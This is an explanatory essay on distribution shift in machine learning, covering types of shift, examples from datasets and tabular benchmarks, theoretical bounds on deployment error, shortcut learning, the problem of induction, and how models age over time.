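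Even if a developer assumes that the shift is factorizable, unlabelled deployment data are not enough to work out what has happened. Tasche notes that if only the new p(x) is known, several factorizable shifts may fit it equally well.

Hidden factors can also produce mixed shifts. Suppose two groups of people look identical in the recorded data, but 10% of one group and 50% of the other default on their loans. If the riskier group grows from a tenth of applicants to half, the default rate among people with the same recorded data rises from 14% to 30%. A bank that hadn't recorded the group would see a concept shift, while one that had would see a covariate shift, because the risk within each group is unchanged.

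Reddy and colleagues argue that a hidden factor usually affects both x and y, so p(x), p(y), p(y given x) and p(x given y) can all change together. If the factor affects only x, and x causes y, a change in the factor produces a covariate shift. If it affects only y, and y causes x, the result is a label shift. In one of their simulations, y rises with x in every environment, but a straight line fitted to all the environments together slopes downwards, because the hidden factor differs between environments.

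### Borderline cases

A change can be both a covariate shift and a label shift. If the medical test were perfect, x would determine y, and a fall in prevalence would leave p(y given x) at 0 or 1, because changing the starting odds can't make a certain result doubtful. Since p(x given y) would also stay fixed, the change would meet both definitions. But a covariate shift isn't always a label shift, even when x determines y. If a classifier learns from photographs of cats and dogs and is then given cartoons of them, every picture may still have one certain label, but p(x given y) has changed. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats certain labels as a special case, because in practice noise and hidden factors usually leave some doubt about y.

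Even data published as a matching training and test set may not be IID. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is one of the most widely used data sets in machine learning. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested its official split and found a distribution shift. Many of the images that stood out were sixes. On average, the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A statistical comparison of the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the researchers' threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, which allowed for the large number of pixels compared.

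This is a covariate shift because the leaning sixes look different but are still sixes. It isn't a label shift because the number of sixes didn't change. Rabanser and colleagues also checked whether the shift harmed a digit classifier and found that it didn't.

SVHN is a collection of house-number images from Google Street View, with 73,257 training images and 26,032 test images. *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (Xiao, Zenn and Bamler, 2023) compared sets of these images using a standard distance that is lower for more similar sets. Two random sets of 10,000 training images were 3.3 apart, but a set of training images and a set of test images were 16.7 apart. Mixing all the images and splitting them again at random reduced the distance between training and test images to 3.3. The same check on CIFAR-10, another popular collection, found no mismatch.

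Again, the shift had little effect on classifiers. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the test set has a larger share of easy images than the training set, but no new kinds of image. However, models that estimate how probable each image is gave higher probabilities to the test images than to the images they had been fitted to, which made their test scores a misleading measure of generalization. The shift changed p(x), which these models estimate, but not p(y given x), which is all a classifier needs.

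### Conflicting definitions of label shift

In the standard definition of label shift, which Rabanser and colleagues and Tasche use, p(y) changes while p(x given y) stays fixed. Some recent papers use the term differently. For example, *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a change in p(y) while p(y given x) stays fixed.

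The prevalence example shows that the two definitions can't both be right. When half the population is ill, 82% of people with a positive result have the disease, and so do 11% of those with a negative result. If these two percentages stayed fixed, the prevalence in any population would be a weighted average of them, so it could never be lower than 11%. A fall in prevalence to 5%, which is an ordinary label shift under the standard definition, would be impossible under Taschin and colleagues' definition.

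A fall to 20% would be possible only if the share of positive results dropped from 55% to 13%. The test's sensitivity would then have to be 51% instead of 90%. The shift Taschin and colleagues define is really a covariate shift that also changes the proportions of the answers.

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* gives a third version of label shift, in which p(x) stays the same and p(y) changes. This can't describe the fall in prevalence either, because p(x) changes when the share of positive results drops from 55% to 23.5%. If p(x) is fixed and p(y) isn't, p(y given x) must have changed, so this version is a kind of concept shift. The difference matters because a developer correcting a model for label shift has to know which quantities carry over from the training data.

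### Which kind is most common in tables of data?

Much of the research on distribution shift has concentrated on covariate shift. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested whether this focus matches the shifts that occur in tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns such as census records. They used five data sets on income, public health insurance, residential mobility, traffic accidents and taxi trips. They trained models on data from one place or period and tested them on data from another, with 22 learning methods and more than 86,000 model configurations.

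*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) presents a method for separating the causes of a fall in accuracy. The method concentrates on inputs that are reasonably common in both sets of data and compares how well the model does on them under the old and the new p(y given x). It attributes the difference to the change in p(y given x) and the rest of the fall to the change in p(x).

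Among 169 pairs of training and deployment data in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, p(y given x) accounted for over half of the fall in 87% of pairs, and for over 60% of it in 70% of pairs. In their introduction, Liu and colleagues give a slightly different figure, attributing 80% of the pairs primarily to p(y given x). The results for seven selected shifts were as follows:

| Task | Shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to p(y given x) |
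|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Residential mobility | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income | Mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

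The researchers created the last shift artificially because natural shifts that consisted mainly of a change in p(x) were so scarce. They took 80% of the training data from younger people and 80% of the test data from older people. Performance fell by 11 points, so a covariate shift can do as much damage as the others when it occurs.

Earlier tabular benchmarks often used subgroup shifts instead, such as training on white men and testing on non-white women. Liu and colleagues found that in five of these, the model did almost as well on the new group as a model trained on that group, which suggests that p(y given x) was much the same in both groups. Conclusions from such benchmarks may therefore not hold when a model trained on data from California is used in Puerto Rico.

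The method counts any change in p(y given x), including one caused by a change in prevalence or by a factor missing from the table, so these figures don't show that definitions changed in most cases. Liu and colleagues think missing factors are the main cause of these changes, since a person's income depends on local economic and political conditions that a census form doesn't record. They expect large changes in p(y given x) to be less common for images and text, where the input usually contains most of what a person needs to answer correctly.

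A revised version of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, still finds that changes in p(y given x) are the most common. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) extends the comparison to 7,650 moves between places in three of the census data sets, and likewise attributes these changes to missing variables and hidden common causes. Reddy and colleagues report evidence that hidden common causes are widespread in the tabular benchmarks researchers use. If so, whether a shift appears as a covariate shift or a concept shift will often depend on which columns the data collectors chose to record.

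## Why does a good test score guarantee so little once the data differ?

A test score estimates a model's error on the distribution p that the test data came from, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far off the estimate is likely to be. In deployment, the cases follow a different distribution, q. To infer the error under q from the error under p, a developer needs to know something about how the two distributions are related, and the test score doesn't provide that information.

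Suppose two spam filters, A and B, give the same verdict on every message that p can produce but opposite verdicts on messages in Portuguese, which p never produces. Their true errors on p are equal, and they get the same score on any test set drawn from p. If q consists entirely of Portuguese messages, A is right exactly when B is wrong. Their deployment errors then add up to 100%, so at least one of the filters is wrong at least half the time. Even a perfect test score is therefore compatible with a deployment error of 50% or more.

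The right answers can also change while the inputs stay the same, as when everyone swaps the words "cat" and "dog". A classifier that used to be wrong about 5% of pictures is now wrong about the other 95%. An error of e becomes 1 − e, so a better test score means a higher deployment error. *Environment and Distribution Shift* concludes that learning a robust classifier is impossible without any assumption about how the training and deployment distributions are related.

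### How far the error can move

A guarantee becomes possible once something limits how much q differs from p. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of cases B:

TV(p, q) = max over B of |q(B) − p(B)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common. For any loss between 0 and 1, the deployment error and the true error differ by at most this distance. To prove it, write L(z) for the model's loss on a case z, meaning an input together with its correct answer. Then, summing over all possible cases,

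deployment error − true error = Σ L(z) × (q(z) − p(z))

Let B be the set of cases that are more probable under q than under p. Cases outside B add zero or less to the sum, so dropping them can't make it smaller. Inside B, L(z) is at most 1, so replacing it with 1 can't make the sum smaller either. The result is q(B) − p(B), which is at most TV(p, q). Swapping p and q gives the same limit in the other direction.

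If the model's true error is 5% and the distance between the original and deployment distributions is 0.1, the deployment error can be up to 15%. It reaches 15% if a tenth of the probability moves from cases the model gets right to cases it gets wrong. If the 5% is instead a test error measured on 10,000 messages, the sampling margin of 1.4 points raises the limit to 16.4%.

The inequality also lets us use a rise in error to infer a minimum distance between two distributions. When the spam filter trained on SpamAssassin was tested on the Enron mail, its error rose from 0.7% to 36.5%, so the distance between those distributions must be at least about 0.36.

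The distance has to be measured over inputs and answers together. If all the labels flip while the pictures stay the same, the distance between the two distributions of pictures is 0. But if each picture has only one possible label in each distribution, the distance between the distributions of labelled pictures is 1, because no picture has the same label in both. The guarantee is then only that the error will be no more than 100%.

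### A distance that developers can estimate

Developers rarely know the total variation distance. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, point out that nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. For example, two samples of photographs will usually have no photograph in common, even if they come from the same distribution. The distance is also stricter than necessary because it covers every possible set of cases, including sets that don't match the mistakes of any model the developer might use.

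Their own bound is for problems with two possible answers. It considers only a class of rules H, such as all the filters that separate spam from other mail with a straight boundary. For any rule in H,

deployment error ≤ true error + D + λ

Test data estimate the true error. D measures how different the inputs are under p and q. Two rules in H may disagree more often under one than under the other, and D is the largest such difference for any pair of rules.

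A developer can estimate D without labels by training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. The worse the classifier does, the smaller D is. If the best classifier of the relevant kind gets 45% of each group wrong, D is 1 − 2 × 0.45, or 0.1. Finding the best one usually takes too much computation, so developers use an approximation.

λ measures whether any single rule suits both distributions. It is the smallest total that a rule in H can achieve when we add its error under p to its error under q. Call the rule that achieves it h*. The proof of the bound compares the developer's rule, h, with h*:

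- In deployment, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree.
- They disagree under q at most D more often than under p.
- Under p, they disagree only where one of them is wrong.

So the deployment error of h is at most its true error plus D plus λ, where λ is the sum of the two errors of h*.

Nobody can estimate λ without deployment labels, because it includes an error in deployment. If all the labels flip, the unlabelled data look the same as before and D is 0, but the two errors of every rule add up to 1, so λ is 1 and the bound is useless. For a spam filter that moves to a new user, λ is small if people generally agree about what spam is and H contains a filter that captures their agreement. A developer has to judge whether both conditions hold.

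Even D takes a lot of data to estimate, and the full theorem adds an allowance for the error in estimating it from samples. For straight boundaries on the 57 numbers in Forman's data and 95% confidence, this allowance exceeds 100 percentage points with 10,000 unlabelled messages from each mailbox, and is still about 16 points with a million from each.

### Separating covariate shift from concept shift

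Other bounds replace λ with a term that measures how much the right answers change. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024), a set of slides from Columbia University, gives one that adds together the total variation distance between the two input distributions and the average difference between the old and new labelling rules. That average is undefined if some inputs occur in only one of the distributions.

A bound from 2026, in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, avoids this difficulty by matching training inputs with nearby deployment inputs. Covariate shift is, roughly, the average distance between matched inputs, and concept shift is the average difference between their answers:

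deployment error ≤ true error + a × covariate shift + b × concept shift

The multiplier a depends on how sharply the model's output and the loss can change, and b on how sharply the loss changes with the correct answer. In one experiment, a network trained on enzymes from 60 families predicted the heat stability of enzymes from 120 other families. The estimated bounds mostly lay just above the actual errors, and the concept-shift term was large. On PACS, a set of images in different styles, the bound was looser but followed the same trend as the error.

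Estimating the concept-shift term requires labelled deployment data. A developer who has such data can estimate the deployment error directly, so the bound is more useful for diagnosing a shift than for guaranteeing performance in advance.

Concept shift also limits how well any model can do on both distributions. In *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021) measure error in bits, by how far a model's probabilities are from the true ones. They prove that the training and test errors add up to at least a certain multiple of the concept shift. If all the labels flip and there are as many new pictures as old ones, the minimum total is 2 bits. A model can reach it only by giving every picture a 50% chance of being a cat.

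### Why a better algorithm doesn't remove the problem

Using unlabelled deployment inputs during training might help an algorithm, but Ben-David and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that it can't replace the assumptions that D and λ are both small. If both are small, ordinary training is enough. If only one is small, no algorithm can guarantee success without deployment labels, even if p(y given x) stays fixed.

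A simplified version of their argument uses the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. The training data contain only odd numbers, all labelled 0, and the deployment data contain only even numbers. Each rule in H gives one label below some threshold and the other above it. Any interval contains almost the same share of the odd numbers as of the even ones, so D is only 0.002. No number occurs in both sets, so no number's label has changed.

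The even numbers might all be labelled 0 or all be labelled 1, and the algorithm receives the same data in both cases. Any label it predicts for an even number is right in one case and wrong in the other, so its two deployment error rates add up to 100%. The argument also works if even numbers have a tiny probability in training, as long as the training sample is unlikely to include any.

Another of their examples concerns importance weighting, which weights each training example by how much more common its kind is in deployment than in training. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the right answer is "yes" except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is "no". The available rules answer "yes" below a threshold and "no" above it. The best threshold is 0.7, which gives wrong answers only for the tenth of inputs above 0.9.

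Suppose all the deployment inputs lie in that top tenth. If the right answer there is still "yes", the original rule is always wrong and a rule trained with importance weighting is always right. If the right answer there has become "no", the reverse is true. In both cases λ is at most 0.2, and the developer has the same training labels and the same unlabelled inputs.

### Are these only worst cases?

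One could object that real deployment data don't alternate with the training data like odd and even numbers. A limit of 15% doesn't mean the actual figure will be 15%, and a model without a guarantee may still work. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues themselves consider it clear that people, animals and machines often adapt successfully. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on a famous story about a failed classifier, argues that biased data sets are a real but exaggerated problem, because people routinely apply image networks in new contexts with considerable success.

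The objection is fair for arbitrary shifts, but a model can fail even when no adversary chooses the shift. This happens when several rules fit the training data equally well and training produces one that doesn't hold for the new data.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call such rules shortcuts when they do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. The *Environment and Distribution Shift* chapter gives an example from a company working on self-driving cars. Labelled photographs of roadsides were expensive, so the company added synthetic images from a game engine to its training data. The resulting roadside detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector had learned to recognize that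 texture.

On the rendered images, the rules "has this texture" and "is a roadside" give the same answers in practice, so a test on held-out images from the engine can't distinguish them. The chapter doesn't name the company or give a source, so this is an anecdote. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives a published example, in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied strongly on surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink can't be relied on when the network is used to help make the diagnosis, because doctors may not have marked the cancers yet.

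### The doubtful story of the tank detector

The best-known example of a shortcut probably never happened, though *Environment and Distribution Shift* presents it as fact. In that version, the US Army photographed a forest without tanks in the early morning and again with tanks at noon. A classifier seemed to separate the two sets perfectly, but it had only learned to tell trees with shadows from trees without them.

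*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of the story, which disagree about the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the network relied on shadows, clouds or how the film was developed. The earliest printed version it gives comes from a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who call the story a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus retold it in a book the same year without using that word.

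The tank story may have started with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In an email quoted in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, Fredkin recalls a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that could detect tanks in a picture. He pointed out that the picture with tanks was taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, and suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright from dim. He doesn't mention in the email whether anyone confirmed this.

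In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall worked on a real project at Philco-Ford to recognize tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports, and he mentioned no failure of this kind. A preliminary study for the project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness. The story illustrates what a shortcut is, but it isn't evidence that shortcuts are common.

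### Equal scores, different models

Better evidence comes from models that differ only in arbitrary details of their training. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from cases like the surgical ink, where relying on the wrong feature improves the test score. Two identically trained models should fail in the same way in those cases, but with underspecification one may fail where the other succeeds.

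In a simple model of an epidemic, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus one divided by the length of the infectious period. A transmission rate of 0.3 a day with a 10-day infectious period gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does a transmission rate of 0.7 with a 2-day period. Early case counts therefore fit both pairs of values equally well, even though the first pair puts about 30% of the population infected at the peak and the second about 4.5%. The forecast a developer gets can depend on the values at which the fitting procedure starts.

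For a larger test, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. They did much the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on another 300 million images. They then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover. Some used corrupted versions of the ImageNet photographs, and one used ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, both in percentage points.

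| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet copies' scores varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images was little or no help in predicting its score on the corrupted ones. In the categories that ObjectNet covers, two ResNet copies gave different labels to about 25% of ordinary images and about 51% of ObjectNet images.

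Most of the accuracy loss was common to all the copies, though. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by an average of 56 points, with a standard deviation of only 2.4 points between copies. The experiment therefore shows that copies with equal test scores can still differ in real ways, but it doesn't show that underspecification is the main reason accuracy falls.

The same thing happened with a medical model designed for real use. Ten versions of a classifier for diabetic eye disease differed only in how their last stage of training began. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. D'Amour and colleagues compared two of the versions in detail and found that their confidence matched the actual frequency of disease almost equally well on images from the four familiar camera types, but that the match differed markedly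 between them on images from the new one.

Models with nearly the same test score can also differ in how much they rely on shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model called BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then measured how closely each version's associations between gender and occupation followed the actual share of women in each job. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Underspecification remains a concern in medicine, where *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) uses clinicians' experience to constrain models for prostate cancer.

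### Assumptions that would restore a guarantee

*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) notes that well-chosen assumptions can make useful guarantees possible. Label shift allows a particularly simple guarantee, because if p(x given y) stays fixed, so does the error rate for each true label. A medical test that misses 10% of ill people and gives a false alarm for 20% of healthy ones will have an overall error between 10% and 20%, whatever the prevalence. The assumption that p(x given y) stays fixed is plausible if a disease only becomes more or less common, but it fails if patients start coming earlier, with milder symptoms, or if a new disease appears.

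Under covariate shift, a guarantee also requires an assumption about how well the training distribution covers the inputs met in deployment. Suppose p(y given x) stays fixed and no input is more than three times as probable in deployment as in training. Each input's contribution to the error can then grow at most threefold, so a true error of 5% can't rise above 15%. A fixed p(y given x) is more plausible for photographs than for tables that leave out important factors. Such a limit on the ratio is hard to check when there are vastly more possible inputs than examples. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, although most of it can be unlabelled.

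The assumption that D and λ are both small is easiest to defend when people already use the same rule in both settings. A noun in a newspaper is usually still a noun in a medical report, so λ is likely to be small for a program that labels parts of speech. A small λ is less likely for a program that predicts eligibility for food stamps, because the rules differ between states. A developer can check D using unlabelled data, but has to judge λ from knowledge of the subject.

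Labelled deployment data require the weakest assumption, which is that later cases will follow the same distribution as the labelled ones. A random sample of 1,000 labelled cases from deployment gives the same margin of 4.3 points as an ordinary test set of that size, and p no longer matters.

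## When does future data stop resembling past data?

Even a labelled sample from deployment describes past data, so relying on it assumes that later cases will be like earlier ones. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about what could justify this assumption.

### The problem of induction

David Hume raised the problem in 1739, in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, an encyclopedia article, sets out the argument using Hume's example of bread. Bread of a certain appearance has always nourished us, so we expect the next loaf to nourish us too. This step relies on what Henderson calls the Uniformity Principle, which holds that cases we haven't observed resemble those we have. Hume considers two kinds of argument for the principle and rejects both:

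- An argument from pure reasoning, as in mathematics, can only establish things whose denial is a contradiction. There is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature changes and the next loaf is poisonous.
- An argument from experience would start from the fact that nature has been uniform up to now. To conclude that it will stay uniform, we would have to assume that the future resembles the past, which is what we set out to prove.

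Hume accepted that people make such inferences and attributed them to habit. Henderson discusses one reply, that we only need to show the next loaf will probably nourish us. Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee of roughly that kind, but it requires all the cases to come from the same distribution, so it assumes uniformity instead of establishing it.

The best-known illustration comes from Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. On the last morning, the chicken had more evidence than ever that it would be fed. In the same chapter, online as Standard Ebooks' *On Induction*, Russell considers the objection that we have experience of the future, because every past day was once a future day and turned out to resemble the days before it. He replies that this is experience of "past futures", and the question is whether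 "future futures" will resemble them. A spam filter that has passed a monthly check for three years has a good record in 36 past futures, which leaves open whether next month's email will resemble the email before it.

Russell accepts a principle of induction: the more often two things have occurred together, and never apart, the more probable it is that they will occur together next time. He thinks experience can neither prove nor disprove this principle. Other knowledge can still change how much weight a record of past cases deserves. Someone who has seen only white swans may reasonably expect the next one to be white, but should be less confident if they also know that colour varies a lot within many species.

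### Which regularities carry over?

In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman added a further difficulty, the "new riddle of induction", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* lists among the treatments of the problem that don't rely on probability. Even if the future resembles the past, we still need to know in which respects. Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. If that date is the start of 2030, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Past observations therefore fit two conflicting predictions equally well, that emeralds first examined in 2030 will be green and that they will be blue.

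Goodman pointed out that whether the definition of "grue" mentions a date depends on the language one starts from, so the date is not a good reason to rule the word out. Let "bleen" be the reverse of "grue", with blue before the date and green after it. Someone brought up with these two words would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise. Goodman's own solution was that we should project the terms that people have successfully projected before. Like Hume's reply, this rests on custom.

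The riddle also arises without invented words. Suppose a shop sells 100, 110 and 121 items in its first three months. Sales may be growing by 10% a month, or the monthly increase may be rising by one item each time, from 10 to 11 and so on. Both rules fit all three figures, and their predictions for the fourth month differ by only 0.1. But for the 51st month, the first rule predicts 11,739 and the second predicts 1,825. More data would settle the choice between these two rules, but there would always be other pairs that agree on all the data seen so far. Which rule a learning algorithm arrives at depends on the inputs it receives and the kinds of rule it can represent, both of which its developer decides.

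### Stationarity and exchangeability

Statisticians have two standard ways of stating precisely that the future resembles the past. A sequence is exchangeable if every ordering of the same cases is equally probable, so that two spam messages followed by a legitimate one are as likely as a legitimate one followed by two spam messages. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that an endless exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no events behaves as if somebody had picked a coin of unknown bias and kept tossing it. If θ is the coin's probability of "yes", then

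P(a particular sequence with k yeses in n tosses) = the average of θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over the possible values of θ

The IID assumption is the case in which θ, the coin's probability of heads, has one fixed value. Under exchangeability, past tosses help predict future ones because they are evidence about the coin's bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the probability of another head after n heads in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

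A chicken that a farmer has fed for 100 days would therefore expect food the next day with probability 101/102, or about 99%. The arithmetic is right, but the days aren't exchangeable, because the farmer can feed the chicken on day 3 and kill it on day 4 but can't do so in the reverse order.

Exchangeability also guarantees that, after a model has made 99 predictions, the size of its next error is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 errors. Barring ties, the next error has a 1% chance of being the largest.

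Stationarity is a weaker assumption. It allows the order of events to matter, but a stretch of any given length must have the same distribution whenever it starts. Rain today can make rain tomorrow more likely, for example, as long as the strength of that connection doesn't change over time. A long stationary record usually lets a forecaster estimate averages and patterns in time, such as how often a dry day follows a wet one. Some stationary processes are exceptions. If one coin toss at the start decides every later result, the record will show only heads or only tails however long it gets.

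Every exchangeable sequence is stationary, but not every stationary sequence is exchangeable, as the weather shows. Past data can be evidence against either assumption, for instance by showing a steady trend. They can't prove that either assumption will hold tomorrow because, as Hume argued, any inference from the past to the future already assumes that the two are alike.

### How the resemblance breaks down

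In practice, future data can differ from past data for several reasons:

- The mechanism changes. If a hospital adds a second scanner, a queue of ten patients means about half the wait it used to.
- The mix of cases changes. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating medical AI, cites a study that followed four models through 1.83 million records over two and a half years. Their performance declined gradually, most noticeably at one year, as the characteristics of the patients changed.
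- The measuring instrument or the definition changes. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of traffic cameras, whose pictures get worse as the lenses wear.
- The record is too short to contain a rare event, such as a severe flood.
- The process uses up whatever keeps it going, as a Ponzi scheme does.
- People respond to the prediction, as spammers do when they rewrite their messages to get past a filter.

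A record can be too short to include rare events even if nothing in the world changes. Suppose a severe flood has a 1% chance of happening in any year, independently of other years. About 90% of ten-year records then contain no flood, and neither do about 60% of fifty-year records. At 95% confidence, ten years without a flood rule out only an annual chance above 26%. A model trained on a record without floods has no examples of one to learn from, even though the IID assumption holds.

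A Ponzi scheme pays its earlier investors with money from later ones. In 1920 Charles Ponzi promised investors in Boston a profit of 50% in 45 days. Suppose a scheme on these terms starts with 100 people who each put in $100, and the operator earns nothing and keeps nothing. Paying them $150 each takes 150 new investors, paying those takes 225, and the number grows by half every round. After 20 rounds, or two and a half years, the operator needs more than 330,000 new investors. After 45 rounds, or five and a half years, the operator needs 8.4 billion, which is more people than there are in the world.

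Until the recruits run out, every investor gets the full amount on time. A model trained on the payments would learn to predict a 50% return with no variation, and a test on held-out payments would confirm it. But the number of recruits grows at a rate that obviously can't last, and someone who could examine the accounts would find no business producing the profits. Bernard Madoff's much slower scheme reported steady returns for well over a decade, through good and bad markets, and collapsed in 2008 when clients asked for more money than it had.

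### Patterns of drift

Distribution shift that happens over time is called drift, and researchers commonly distinguish four patterns:

- In sudden drift, a new distribution replaces the old one at a particular moment, such as the day a new tax rule takes effect.
- In gradual drift, the two distributions overlap for a while and cases from the new one become more and more common. People replace their phones one at a time, so pictures from a new type of camera slowly take over.
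- In incremental drift, the distribution itself moves through intermediate stages, as when a lens wears and every picture is slightly worse than last year's.
- In recurring drift, an earlier distribution comes back. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a recommendation system that works throughout the winter but goes on suggesting Santa hats long after Christmas. Those suggestions will be good again next December.

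Many writers call any slow change "gradual", but it can matter whether a new source is replacing an old one or a single source is changing. If a model gets 4% of pictures from an old camera wrong and 20% from its replacement, its error halfway through the changeover is 12%. All of the extra mistakes are on pictures from the new camera, which can be identified and used for retraining or sent to a person. When a lens wears slowly, there is no such group of pictures to separate out.

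### Splitting by date

A random split can hide any of these patterns. Suppose a price rises by 1 every week, from 1 to 100, and a model predicts each week's price by copying the price from the nearest week in its training data. If the developer holds back 20 weeks at random, nearly all of them are next to a training week, and the usual error is 1. If the developer holds back the last 20 weeks, the nearest training week is always week 80, so the errors run from 1 to 20 and average 10.5.

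With the random split, the model only has to fill gaps between weeks in its training data, but in use it has to predict weeks after the record ends. A random split can also hide sudden drift, because cases from before and after the change end up in both the training and the test data.

Splitting by date, which Seldin suggested for product reviews, fixes this but has other weaknesses. A single split tests the model on only one later period, so a developer who trains on January to September and tests on October to December may mistake a Christmas drop in performance for a lasting decline. The later period may also be harder for any model, even one trained on recent data.

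*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), a study of clinical predictions, deals with the last problem by comparing an old model with one trained in the year of the test. It uses the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The effect of ageing is the share of the newer model's advantage over guessing that the older model lacks:

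ageing effect = (AUC of new model − AUC of old model) / (AUC of new model − 0.5)

If the new model scores 0.80 and the old one 0.74, the effect is 0.06/0.30, or 20%. The researchers average this over every year for which they have both models, so that one unusual year counts for less.

### How models age

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to measure how models age across different fields. They used 32 data sets, covering the weather in Basel, delays at four hospital clinics and 15 American airports, and the prices of 11 shares. They applied four standard learning methods to each data set and simulated 20,000 deployments for each of the 128 combinations. In each simulation, they picked a random date, trained a model on the year before it, and tested the model after a random delay. They then divided the model's squared error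 after the delay by its squared error at the time of training.

They found that models got worse with age in 91% of the combinations, even though they had picked data sets without abrupt changes and models that did well at first. This figure includes both slow and sudden declines. In some cases the typical error hardly changed, but the errors varied more. On one weather data set, a neural network predicted accurately for about a year and then deteriorated abruptly, while a simple linear model stayed accurate for several years.

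Errors also rose and fell with the seasons in some of the hospital and airport data, where the delays themselves showed no visible seasonal pattern. Training on three months of weather data instead of a full year made the seasonal swings in error larger. A longer history covers more of the cycle but also contains more outdated cases, so it isn't obvious how much history to train on.

Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift and that its causes lie in the models. Their comparison of the two weather models shows that the choice of model matters a great deal. But if every day's data were independent draws from one distribution, a model's age couldn't affect its expected error. Choosing the training dates at random doesn't remove changes that happen between training and use. A more cautious reading is that models age only if the data depend on time in some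 way, and that the model determines how much damage this does.

Later work has found that accuracy falls at very different rates. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained many types of neural network on all the data up to a given date, tested them on earlier and later periods, and repeated this for a series of dates. One task was to classify 37,921 American high-school portraits, taken between 1905 and 2013, by the sex recorded for each pupil. The best image networks averaged about 93% on held-out portraits from the end of their training period and 79% on later ones. The smallest of the simplest networks fell only from 69% to 62%, but was still less accurate on average. The differences between the networks disappeared for portraits taken many decades after the training period.

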